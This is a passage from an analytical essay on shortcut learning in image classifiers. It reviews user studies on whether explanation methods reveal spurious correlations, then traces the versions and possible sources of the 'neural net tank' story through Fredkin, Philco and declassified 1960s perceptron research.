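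They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, none of them LIME. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier on a scale from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". The median ratings for the three methods were 2, 2 and 3 when the classifier relied on the background, and 4, 4 and 3 when it was sound. Most participants who saw the faulty classifier said the maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

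By contrast, participants firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that the shortcut was the only one of this experiment's four faults for which participants didn't rely on the predictions. They also needed an explanation most for this fault, and their verdict on it was hesitant.

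Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later asked, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, whether explanations help somebody who doesn't know what the shortcut might be. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. For hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they added one of three signals to the training pictures of a single class: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

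To confirm that a classifier had learned the signal, the researchers added the signal to pictures the classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class associated with it. They called a classifier "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did, whichever signal and class they tested. This gave them pairs of classifiers, one with a known fault and one without.

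They compared heat maps using a similarity index on which 1 means identical, treating values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The results from four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays show three separate difficulties.

When the X-ray contained the tag, the faulty classifier's maps matched an ideal map of the tag fairly well, with similarity values from 0.65 to 0.81. For the blurred background, the values were only 0.13 to 0.21. This kind of explanation can therefore fail to reveal a shortcut that covers much of the picture without forming a visible object, even when somebody is looking for it.

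The maps also marked the tag when the classifier didn't use it. For the normal classifier, their match with the ideal map was still 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag marked might reject a sound classifier.

If the X-rays the engineer happened to inspect had no tag, the map had nothing obvious to mark. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two classifiers' maps on such X-rays and concluded that the maps wouldn't alert anyone to the fault. Their numbers are less clear. One method gave a similarity of 0.75, but the other three gave 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own standard, so the maps did differ. In practice, though, the engineer has only one classifier, so she has no second map to compare and can't see the difference.

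The paper's user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned one of two groups that the classifier might rely on misleading signals. Participants then rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale, using either predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces heat maps. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Influence functions list the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

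| | Not warned: sound classifier | Not warned: faulty classifier | Warned: sound classifier | Warned: faulty classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had received no warning, because none led them to reject the faulty classifier. Among those who had been warned, only users of TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. The conclusion is fair if the aim is to keep faulty classifiers out of use, but the explanations may still have had some effect. In the table, participants who had received no warning gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, that rating was also a point lower than the sound classifier's.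 The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough to change the decision.

Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. People who received a warning but no explanations gave the faulty classifier a higher median rating than the sound one. This is probably noise, and it is a reason not to read much into one-point differences elsewhere in the table.

These results are compatible with those of Ribeiro and colleagues. The 27 students had studied machine learning and saw two revealing mistakes and a shortcut that filled much of the picture. The engineer in the later paper may see only correct predictions and have no reason to think of a hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues accept that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal if the user examines pictures containing the signal and asks about the class associated with it. They didn't test LIME in 2022, so their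 results apply to it only by analogy. A blurred background would cause the same trouble for LIME, since greying out a patch removes the blur along with everything else in it.

### Replies in defence of explanations

The most direct reply is *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), whose subtitle reverses the claim, "Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations". It proposes a score for how well an explanation method can reveal a shortcut that isn't known in advance, and the score can be compared across heat maps, concepts and other kinds of explanation. If some methods score well, a poor result for SmoothGrad or TCAV is no reason to reject all of them. But a method's output can contain the necessary information without a person noticing it, and the disputed result from 2022 was partly about what people noticed.

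*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) blames the choice of method. It recommends testing whether a method's explanations follow the classifier's actual behaviour before using them to look for shortcuts. In one of its examples, a classifier has learned to associate aeroplanes with blue sky. One method marks both the aeroplane and the sky, which would leave a user unsure, while another marks the sky as the important feature. The second method did better in the tests and in a trial on a classifier with a known shortcut. However, in experiments by Colin and colleagues, the methods that did best on a standard measure of faithfulness were among the least useful to people. The two papers measure faithfulness differently, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but a good score on such a test may not predict what a user will understand.

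Another reply is that people should be able to examine many explanations together, since a snow patch that could be an accident in one photograph forms a pattern if it recurs in 50. Ribeiro and colleagues had a procedure for selecting a varied set of text explanations for people to read, but they left extending it to photographs for later work because patches in different pictures have no common vocabulary. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, do something similar for sound. They collect the moments that explanations mark in many recordings, group them into recurring concepts, and have a person check the groups. In one case this revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. They report that the procedure reliably uncovers shortcuts on data in which they controlled the correlations.

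This addresses a weakness of the earlier experiments, because a person can recognise laughter in a group of clips without having suspected it. It works less well for a shortcut that people can't name or perceive. Adebayo and colleagues examined a similar approach for images, which divides them into segments and groups the segments into concepts. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

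### User studies since 2025

Recent studies with human participants have mostly addressed other questions. *DEXTER* (2025) introduces a method that explains a classifier with generated pictures and text, and had 100 online participants judge how well the pictures matched the regions the classifier relied on. In one demonstration, the five most active features for the class "dog sled" were all listed as spurious in an existing catalogue, but the participants weren't trying to discover a fault. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the husky and wolf results of Colin and colleagues again, without new participants.

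*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives people a narrower task. The software shows a photograph beside an altered version, and the person decides whether to add the altered version to the training data or discard it. As a control, a "random teacher" makes the same decisions by chance, which shows whether any improvement comes from the person's judgement or from having more pictures. The 2016 experiment had no such comparison. But most of the results come from an automatic teacher, a network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Only some of the experiments use a human teacher, and in those the software has already isolated the change the person must judge.

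*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a task closer to a search for shortcuts. Participants reviewed the visual features or named concepts used by two classifiers and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the class. But the instructions had already explained what a shortcut is, using the example of a classifier that associates wolves with snow. The participants had therefore been warned, like one of the groups in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. The researchers had also added some potentially misleading concepts to one classifier's list.

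## The versions of the tank story and where they disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a fault into their husky classifier, so they could describe it exactly. In the tank story the fault surprises everyone, and its tellers disagree about when it happened, what the photographs showed and how people discovered the mistake. The writer Gwern Branwen collected more than twenty versions, dating from 1992 to 2017, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. Ten of them show most of the variation.

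### Ten versions in order of date

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) has the earliest printed version in the collection. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of artificial intelligence, wrote it with his brother Stuart. He tells the story again in the new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), a book he first published in 1972.

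The next two versions are hard to put in order. *Quantitative Analysis of Multivariate Data Using Artificial Neural Networks* (Goodacre, Neal and Kell, 1996) credits the story to the BBC television programme Horizon. The journal received the paper in April 1994 and accepted it in January 1996, and Goodacre, Neal and Kell could have added the passage at any time in between. Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wrote his version on 12 September 1994 for RISKS Digest (1994), an online forum about the dangers of computers, in a discussion of whether a bank could hide unlawful lending decisions inside a neural network.

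Fraser (1998) published a longer version on the web. N. Katherine Hayles included one in her 2006 essay "Computing the Human", and Gordon Rugg included one in a 2007 statistics textbook. Yudkowsky's 2008 online essay *Magical Categories* gives the most detail about training and testing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, told the story on camera in January 2011 for the Web of Stories video *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told it to a New York Times reporter for *Why Stanford Researchers Tried to Create a ‘Gaydar’ Machine* (2017).

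For Goodacre and colleagues, Hayles and Rugg, the wording in the table comes from Branwen's collection.

| Teller | Claimed period | Subject of the photographs | Confound | How the failure came to light | Does the teller vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | "early days of the perceptron" | woods with and without partly hidden tanks | tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud | the researchers' new pictures of the same woods | no: a "legend" |
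| Dreyfus, 1992 | early days of neural networks | forest with and without partly hidden tanks | tanks in sun, empty forest under cloud | the researchers' new pictures of the same forest | yes |
| Goodacre and colleagues, submitted 1994 | none | forest scenes with and without camouflaged tanks | tanks in sun, empty scenes under cloud | a new set of pictures, origin not given | yes, citing Horizon |
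| Pereira in RISKS Digest, 1994 | none | scenes with and without tanks | average brightness | new images from the client | no: asks whether it happened |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | trees with and without tanks behind them | tanks under cloud, trees alone in sun | new photographs commissioned by the Pentagon | no: "might be apocryphal" |
| Hayles, 2006 | none | real tanks and plywood cutouts | one set under cloud, the other under a clear sky | a third set with both kinds in one landscape | no: "perhaps apocryphal" |
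| Rugg, 2007 | none, but the Warsaw Pact has tanks | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks in Arizona sun, the others on grey winter days | a demonstration for the military | no: "probably an urban legend" |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | "once upon a time" | trees with and without camouflaged tanks | tanks under cloud, trees alone in sun | the Pentagon's own tests | no: "might or might not be fact" |
| Minsky for Web of Stories, 2011 | none, but the classifier is a perceptron | forest with and without camouflaged tanks | two rolls of film, developed differently | the researchers noticed "a few hours later" | yes |
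| Poggio in The New York Times, 2017 | none | American and Russian tanks | American tanks in sun, Russian tanks under cloud | analysts realised later | no: a "classic parable" |

### Who vouches for the story

Only three of the ten tellings present the story as fact. One of these is in a book by Dreyfus, who also called the story a legend in an article that same year. Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that the article and book tell the story in nearly the same words, except that the book leaves out "the legend of". Someone who read only the book would think it was describing something the army did.

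The book also differs from the article in smaller ways. It says that the researchers photographed the tanks "on a later day", which prepares the reader for the change in the weather, and that the network "had apparently learned" the difference between woods with and without shadows, where the article has "had learned". The book therefore states the events more firmly and the explanation slightly less firmly. Both texts date from 1992, and neither shows which wording is older, so Dreyfus may have taken the word "legend" out, or he and his brother may have put it in.

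Minsky's version sounds better informed than most, partly because he first tells a story he knew first-hand. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of classifier, to distinguish the scores of Bach chorales from those of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Minsky looked through the data and saw that one set had single whole notes in a lower corner of each page, while the other usually had four quarter notes there. His friend checked and confirmed that the machine was using the corner. Minsky shows no such first-hand knowledge of the tank case. He says that "a similar thing" happened at "one of our research institutions" in the United States, but names neither the institution nor anyone who worked there.

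The other tellers did not become more or less doubtful over time. The earliest printed version calls the story a legend, and the one in The New York Times calls it a parable. Between those two, some textbooks and lecture notes treat the story as doubtful and others present it as fact. A 2012 introduction to artificial intelligence by Blay Whitby calls it a "famous AI urban myth", while a 2003 textbook on computer organization by Linda Null and Julie Lobur says that the US military carried out such a project.

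### Sun, cloud and who stands under them

The versions disagree about the weather. In the 1992 versions and the paper by Goodacre and colleagues, the tanks are in sunshine and the empty woods are under cloud. In Fraser's and Yudkowsky's versions, the weather is reversed.

The rest of Branwen's collection suggests that this isn't random. Some versions compare photos with tanks to photos without them and give the weather for each. Of these, every one before Fraser's puts the tanks in sun, including a 1997 book by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein. From 1998 on, nearly all put them under cloud: Fraser, Yudkowsky, Null and Lobur's textbook, a 2001 book on cellular automata by Andrew Ilachinski, a 2003 technical report by David Gerhard and a 2012 book by Dennis Polis. Somebody probably switched the weather in the 1990s, and later tellers copied the change. But there are few versions to compare, and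 a teller may have known the story for years before writing it down.

Some versions show direct evidence of copying. Fraser and the Null and Lobur textbook both describe 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, half of each set held back from training, a suspicious Pentagon, and random results on new pictures. Both then joke that the authorities are now the "proud owner" of an expensive machine for telling sunny days from cloudy ones. Null and Lobur must have drawn on Fraser or on a source they shared, but their version lacks Fraser's warning that the story "might be apocryphal". Yudkowsky also has the 200 photographs, the division into halves and the Pentagon, though he writes that he had seen the story in several places. Branwen notes that a passage in a 2000 book by Hugh Cartwright closely follows Goodacre and colleagues. The more than twenty versions are therefore not all independent.

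In versions with two armies, the enemy tanks are usually the ones photographed in bad weather. Rugg and Poggio both put the Warsaw Pact or Russian tanks under cloud, as does USS Clueless' *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001), a blog post about aerial reconnaissance. In notes for a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the friendly tanks appear under a spotless blue sky and the enemy tanks in blurred spy photographs. The exception is a 2000 software tutorial by Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat, in which the Soviet tanks are in bright sun and the American ones under cloud.

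The versions that compare an army's own tanks with the enemy's explain the confound. An army has good photographs of its own tanks and has to use whatever it can get of the enemy's, so the two sets would almost automatically differ in quality. If the story instead compares a forest with tanks to the same forest without them, the teller has to supply a reason for the difference or leave it to luck. In Whitby's version, the army was using the range in the morning and the photographer came back after lunch to take the same views without tanks, so the network learned the angle of the shadows. In *Those Silly AI programs* (Miller, 2005), a message to a robotics newsgroup, the photographers photographed the tanks in the morning and cars and other vehicles in the afternoon, and the network used the colour of the sky.

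The story works the same whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather, since a network can use either as evidence for a tank. That may be why this detail changes so often between versions.

### What the versions share

In all ten versions in the table, someone trains a classifier for military use on two sets of photographs, and it separates them very well. The sets later turn out to differ in overall light as well as subject, and the classifier had used the light. None of the ten names a researcher, laboratory, project or report. Goodacre and colleagues come closest to giving a reference when they mention a television programme they saw or heard about "some time ago".

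In two versions outside the table, the systems detect trees rather than differences in light. A 2015 Reddit post says the US Army tested image-recognition systems for missiles on NATO tanks in northern Germany and that the systems responded to trees. One of Branwen's readers recalls reading in 1990 about a program meant to distinguish Russian, European and American tanks that had learned to find trees, because the Russian tanks stood in forests and the American ones on open ground. Chris Brew told Branwen's readers in 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets".

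The claimed dates can't all be right. Versions that call the network a perceptron suggest the late 1950s or the 1960s. Fraser puts the project in the 1980s. Ilachinski, writing in 2001, says that it happened "recently" and that the network learned by backpropagation, a way of training multilayer networks that researchers widely adopted only in the 1980s. The Rice lecture places it in Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. That war can't be the origin if the reader who recalls a 1990 lecture about the story remembers the year correctly, and Dreyfus was already telling a similar story in a BBC documentary series by November 1991. Each date might refer to a different incident, but then it would be odd for the incidents to share a plot and for none of them to have a name attached.

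### What kind of failure each version describes

Nearly everyone who tells the story blames the photographs, which would mean the problem was sampling bias. A version fits that explanation if the network passes a test on held-out photographs but fails an independent test. If it fails on the held-out photographs, that suggests overfitting instead.

| Version | Reported success | Reported failure | Type of failure |
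|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus; Dreyfus | held-out photographs | new pictures of the same woods | sampling bias |
| Pereira | original training and test sets | the client's images | sampling bias |
| Fraser; Yudkowsky | 100 held-out photographs | the Pentagon's photographs | sampling bias |
| Rugg | photographs the network hadn't seen | a new batch at a live demonstration | sampling bias |
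| Goodacre and colleagues; Hayles | the original pictures | a new set of pictures | sampling bias according to the teller, but overfitting would also fit |
| Minsky; Poggio | 100% on the original pictures | none | sampling bias according to the teller, with no test to confirm it |
| Ilachinski; Polis | Ilachinski: the training images; Polis: none | images outside the training set | overfitting, if those images came from the same collection |

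The new photographs from the same woods, the client's images and the live demonstration are all independent tests, so these versions describe the same fault. They differ in how much changes between the two tests. In Dreyfus's version, the researchers return to the same place, presumably with the same cameras, and a change in the weather is enough to reveal the fault. In Pereira's version, the client supplies its own pictures, which could differ from the originals in many ways besides brightness, so the cause would be harder to find.

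Several tellers say that the network did no better than chance on the new pictures, and this can be checked. Suppose that half of the new photographs show tanks. Let p be the share of the tank photographs taken in sun, and q the share of the empty ones taken in sun. A network that answers "tank" whenever it is sunny will then be right on a share

(p + 1 − q) / 2

of the photographs. In the original collection p is 1 and q is 0, so the network is always right. It falls to one half whenever p and q are equal, for example if the researchers take all the new pictures on one day. If they happened to photograph the tanks under cloud and the empty woods in sun, it would be wrong every time. The "chance" result therefore makes sense, but only if the weather in the new pictures has nothing to do with the tanks.

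If all the new pictures came from one sunny day, the network would label every one "tank". It would score 50%, but the results wouldn't look random, and somebody would surely notice that all the answers were the same. Fraser's "completely random" results, and the mixture of right and wrong answers in Rugg's demonstration, require pictures from days with different weather. The Rice lecture describes this pattern correctly, with robot tanks that fire at nothing on a sunny day and at everything on an overcast one.

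In Ilachinski's version, the network learns every image in the database but does no better than chance on images that weren't in the training set. Ilachinski blames the database, in which tanks appeared mostly under heavy cloud or in shadow. But if the other images came from the same database, the network had memorised its training images instead of learning to recognise the clouds. The explanation works only if they came from somewhere else, and Ilachinski doesn't say whether they did. Polis also says the network failed on "a different set of photos" without saying where they came from.

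Gerhard's version has a different error. He writes that the test pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, and that the network was identifying sunshine. Such a network would have separated the two groups perfectly, so he presumably meant the training data.

The textbook by Null and Lobur reports a failure that doesn't fit the network it describes. Null and Lobur first describe a network with one output for each pixel, which should be on if the pixel belongs to a tank, and then say that the military's project was "exactly like the one we just described". A network that had learned only the colour of the sky couldn't have marked which pixels belonged to a tank, so the failure they report requires a network that gives a single answer for the whole picture.

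Two of the less familiar versions contain better tests than the well-known ones. In Whitby's, the researchers show the network a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank, and the network still labels it "tank". Some of the team become suspicious because the label is correct but nothing visible in the picture could have revealed the tank. In the Reddit version, the testers put other vehicles in the same forests and get nearly as many hits as with tanks, then put tanks in a desert and get none. The training data included neither of these combinations of label and background, and testing both shows that the system relies on the trees rather than the tank.

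In a 2017 blog post, Harrowell tells a version in which a network in the 1980s looks for Soviet tanks in reconnaissance pictures, and it works until someone notices that the Red Army usually trained in good weather. The correlation between tanks and sunshine would then come partly from the army's habits, not only from careless photography. Like the link between waterbirds and water, it would also hold outside the collection, for as long as the army kept to those habits. A network that relied on it could keep scoring well in peacetime, even on pictures from a new flight or satellite, and fail only when the tanks moved in the rain.

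## The search for a source of the tank story

None of the ten tellings names a laboratory. Jeff Kaufman, Gwern Branwen and readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, have tried to trace the story to one. Their searches turned up a set of military images too recent to be the source, a real tank detector from the early 1960s, and an email from a man who claimed that the story began with him.

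### What Kaufman concluded

A LessWrong reader called pedanterrific suggested a report on images from Fort Carson, a US Army post, dated November 1993. The reader thought it almost certainly wasn't the source of the story, unless retellings had greatly exaggerated it, but added that it "may well be the original study" and was probably the most widely reused set of images in the field. In *Detecting Tanks*, Kaufman ruled it out by its date, because Dreyfus and his brother had printed the story in 1992. Chris Brew remembered hearing the story in 1984, which would rule it out by a wider margin.

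Kaufman thought it "pretty likely" that somebody had made the story up to illustrate a common mistake, and gave three reasons. First, even the earliest versions he found were told with doubt, although he assumed the events would have been only five to ten years old in 1992. Second, the story flatters listeners by letting them feel cleverer than the experts, who presumably knew their job. Third, many people must have worked on projects of this kind, yet nobody had come forward to say what really happened.

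In October 2017 Kaufman added that a commenter had found *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964), a paper that "looks like it could be it". He withdrew his assumption about the dates, since people had worked on the problem much earlier than he had thought. The earlier date also weakens his third reason, because by 2015 few people who had worked on such a project around 1963 would have been left to correct the story. However, one person from that period, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, had written to Eliezer Yudkowsky about the story in February 2013, almost three years before Kaufman's post.

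### What Branwen concluded

Branwen's conclusion is firmer, though its wording varies. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* says in its opening summary that the events "probably" never happened, while its introduction calls the story "definitely not real as usually told". The stronger wording applies only to the usual version, which includes an army, a forest and a failed second test.

Part of the argument is that true stories leave a trail of documents. People often say, for example, that the organisers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College expected one student to solve computer vision in a summer. That claim goes back to a real 1955 proposal, which said that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. But every chain of citations for the tank story ends with a recent teller, often Dreyfus. The story also has the usual features of an urban legend, such as a moral, a joke,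 a respected institution and many contradictory versions.

These marks show that people have reshaped the story, but they don't show that people invented it. The Dartmouth tale has several of the same marks, yet it has a documentary source. The versions contradict each other, so at most one can be right in every detail, but they could all still come from a real event. Branwen therefore also looks for an origin, and proposes that the story grew out of a remark by Fredkin.

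### Fredkin's remark in Los Angeles

Fredkin told Yudkowsky that the story "comes from me". He wrote that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk, Fredkin said that the picture with the tanks was obviously made on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

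Branwen calls Fredkin's question speculative, but only part of it was a guess. Fredkin said he could see the difference in weather, and he guessed that the network relied on it. He doesn't report how the speaker replied or whether anybody tested the idea. Branwen infers that nobody confirmed it, because Fredkin knew the field well and would have heard and said so. That is reasonable, though the email is only a short recollection and Fredkin may not have tried to follow up.

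Unlike later versions, Fredkin's account includes no test on new pictures and no complaint from the Pentagon, and the flaw comes to light during the talk. He also mentions only two pictures. If the researchers trained the network on just one of each kind, any difference between the two would have predicted the label, and the weather would have been only the most noticeable one. Perhaps they had many pictures and the speaker showed two as examples. In that case, Fredkin couldn't have known from those two whether the rest differed in the same way.

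One detail supports Fredkin's claim to be the source. He remembers the tanks in sunshine, as in the earliest printed versions, whereas the version Yudkowsky had published puts them under cloud. Fredkin therefore probably didn't take the weather from Yudkowsky. But he could have picked up the detail from one of the early versions during the preceding twenty years, or matched them by luck, since the choice is only between sun and cloud. No record from the time confirms any part of his account.

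### Philco's tank detector

Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked for the Philco Corporation in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, describe a two-level statistical procedure for detecting "complex targets in aerial photography". At the first level, a set of functions makes preliminary decisions about features in small areas of the picture. They designed these functions from sample pictures of the target and of other things. The second level combines the preliminary decisions into one.

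In a simplified form, let sⱼ be 1 if small area j looks more like part of a tank than like background, and 0 if it doesn't. The second level then answers "tank" if

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₘsₘ > t

where each weight aⱼ reflects how much that area's evidence counts, and t is a threshold. Kanal described the design again in the foreword to a 1991 book, which Branwen quotes. The first-level units looked at overlapping patches of the image and fed two further levels of weighted units. Philco's researchers calculated the weights from the statistics of their samples. They did not correct them step by step after each mistake, as one does when training a perceptron.

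According to Branwen's reading of the paper, the pictures were tiny, pure black-and-white images made from aerial photographs. The aircraft apparently flew too low for clouds to appear in them, and the lighting looks similar throughout, perhaps because the researchers controlled it. The paper mentions no failure, and no field use or further testing that could have revealed one. A 1962 report on the same research shows that the team already wanted to correct its pictures for altitude and brightness before classifying them.

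Branwen also notes that the number of images resembles the number in the story. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dreyfus, Pereira, and Goodacre and colleagues give no numbers. Among the dated versions, Fraser's from 1998 is the first to mention 200 photographs, 100 of each kind. If the number did come from Philco, it reached Fraser without passing through Dreyfus, whom Branwen regards as the main source of the later versions. Somebody could equally have invented such a round number.

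Kanal remembered the project as a success. He wrote in his foreword that the method worked well enough for the Army agency sponsoring it to classify the final reports of the previously unclassified project. The funding promised to the team then went to a group working on coherent optical filtering, a way of searching for shapes by passing light through the photograph instead of calculating electronically.

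Kanal had a reason to remember his method favourably, and an agency may classify work on aerial reconnaissance for reasons other than its success. Even so, he is the only named person known to have built a tank detector in the 1960s and described it afterwards, and his account is the opposite of the story.

### Whether Fredkin was talking about Philco

Branwen connects the two accounts through a series of guesses. Kanal and Randall present their early work sometime between 1960 and 1963. Fredkin, in the audience, raises a possible flaw, and nobody can answer him on the spot. As people repeat his remark, the possible flaw becomes an actual one. Because the Army has classified Philco's results, no one publishes a correction. Later tellers have to invent a reason for the difference in brightness and a way for the researchers to discover it, and a version eventually reaches Dreyfus. Branwen presents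 this sequence as a possibility, and no document supports its first step.

Fredkin doesn't name the speaker or the company, and Kanal doesn't mention Fredkin or Los Angeles in his recollection. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 1964 conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. "About half a century" before 2013 could just about mean 1964, but the talk could have taken place at that conference only if it met in Los Angeles, which Branwen doesn't claim. Branwen dates the talk earlier and guesses that it took place at Caltech or the RAND Corporation. The theory therefore requires a second, unrecorded talk by researchers from a company in Pennsylvania. Such a talk is quite possible, but so is one by any other group working on the problem.

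The two descriptions also differ on what kind of machine it was. "Random net" fits an early perceptron, in which the builders wired the light sensors to the next layer at random, but it poorly describes a system whose designers calculated its features and weights from statistics.

They also disagree about the pictures. Fredkin found it obvious that one was sunny and the other cloudy, whereas Branwen thinks Philco's photographs all had similar lighting. If Branwen is right, Fredkin was probably looking at someone else's photographs, unless Philco had shown different ones earlier. In that case, we can't use the pictures in the 1964 paper to judge whether Fredkin's criticism was fair.

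Branwen wonders whether the remark prompted Philco to convert its pictures to black and white. But the 1962 report already described a step that removes absolute brightness, so a remark made in 1963 would have come too late to prompt that step.

Harley, Kanal and Randall, researchers at Philco, published an article on automatic imagery screening in 1968, and Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprinted it. Kanal says that the article argued for their approach over optical and trainable systems. They could have used it to answer a damaging rumour, if they had heard one.

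The connection matters because Branwen claims that the research behind the story couldn't have had the fault, since the researchers had assembled their pictures properly. This is true of Philco at most. If Fredkin was criticising another group's network, Philco's careful work isn't evidence about it.

### Secret research on perceptrons

Branwen rejects the possibility that the story came from another Army project. Branwen argues that other projects should have left reports that the government would have declassified by now, and that tanks don't seem to have been a major subject of early neural network research. Declassified files from the Central Intelligence Agency weaken both points.

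In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2023) used these files to reconstruct a secret programme at the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which examined spy photographs for the US government. Satellites were returning film faster than the centre's staff could look at it. In October 1960 its director, Arthur Lundahl, asked for machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and recognise targets by their shape. From 1963 to 1966 the centre investigated whether the perceptron could help. The original perceptron machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors arranged in a square. The Navy was about to stop paying for its development.

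The centre's staff attended briefings on two machines in March 1963. CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) describes the perceptron research as thorough but slow. Conflex, short for "conditioned reflex computer", was a newer machine by a different group, and its prototype had been running since November 1962. An attached paper explains how to find objects in an aerial photograph by comparing each point with the points around it, or by tracing sharp edges. The system would then pass each object to the recognition machine as a black silhouette on white, so the machine's input would not include the sky or the light in the original photograph.

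The paper lists "tanks" among the objects to be found, along with buildings, aircraft and ships. A few lines later it gives storage tanks as an example of the same kind of object, so "tanks" may not mean armoured vehicles.

*Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) leaves no such doubt. It covers tests of a scanner designed to handle objects in any position or orientation. The researchers, whose names the censors removed, had planned to connect the scanner to Conflex. When Conflex broke down, they simulated it on ordinary computers. The simulation went through the training pictures repeatedly, adjusting its weights after each mistake, until it made none.

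In one experiment they trained it to distinguish tanks from a background of natural terrain and other man-made objects, then tested it on different pictures. It recognised 88.9% of the tank samples and 61.4% of the background samples, and the report gives an overall score of 84.3%. That overall score flatters the machine. If x is the share of test samples that showed tanks, then

88.9x + 61.4(1 − x) = 84.3

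which makes x about 0.83. A machine that answered "tank" every time would therefore have scored about 83%.

This is a real tank classifier from the right decade, but its results don't match the story. In the story, weather separates the two sets of photographs completely, so the network gets every held-out picture right. This machine misjudged almost four in ten background samples, so it wasn't using a shortcut that reliable, though it could have used a weaker one. The paper suggests that "over-training", which is close to what people now call overfitting, might explain some of the mistakes, because the machine was trained until it made no errors on the training samples.

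They also knew that the total amount of light could mislead a machine. For a separate test with triangles, squares and other shapes, they made every shape let through the same amount of light, so that only the outlines would differ. They report no such precaution for the tank photographs. In an appendix, they complain that each company seemed to choose test photographs that suited its own device, "since good results promote any program". They ask for a shared library showing each kind of target in different surroundings and seasons and on film of varying quality. They evidently understood in 1966 that an unrepresentative collection could mislead them, whether or not differences in weather had ever misled anyone.

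Other groups were working on similar machines. A contract document from January 1966, which O'Connor quotes, lists a Tactical Target Recognizer for the Army, an Air Force device and Minos II, which Stanford was building for the Army's Fort Monmouth. According to the document, all of them had "serious deficiencies when related to the ultimate operation requirements". The passage doesn't specify the deficiencies, which could have ranged from slow scanning to a network that had learned to recognize the weather instead of the targets.

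Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute also looked for ways to simplify photographs before giving them to a machine. Duda and Munson (1967), in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, describe a photographic process that removes shades of grey and leaves solid outlines around the main features of a landscape. Like the Philco and silhouette projects, this work aimed to discard most of the information about brightness. These projects are therefore poor candidates for the source of a story about a network that measured how bright the day was, at least once such a step was in place.

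### Whether Minsky knew of a real case

Minsky's version is the only one by a leading researcher of the period that presents the mistake as confirmed. He is also the only person in Branwen's collection who blames the developing of the film. That explanation is more practical than a change in the weather, so it could have come from someone who had worked on the project.

But Minsky told the story in 2011, decades after the event, and without the first-hand detail he gave in his story about the Bach scores. He was also the perceptron's best-known critic. According to O'Connor, the book Minsky wrote with Seymour Papert stopped most funding for perceptrons for many years. A critic would probably have heard such stories and remembered them. Minsky and Fredkin were colleagues at MIT, so Minsky may have been repeating Fredkin's remark with a different cause for the brightness.

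Branwen also records that in 2017 Tom White attributed to Minsky a version told in MIT classes about twenty years earlier, in which the results were classified. That secrecy fits Kanal's memory of the Philco reports, but it would fit most military research of the time.

The accounts from or about the 1960s compare as follows.

| | Fredkin | Philco | Minsky | 1966 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Los Angeles | Blue Bell, Pennsylvania | "one of our research institutions" | removed by censors |
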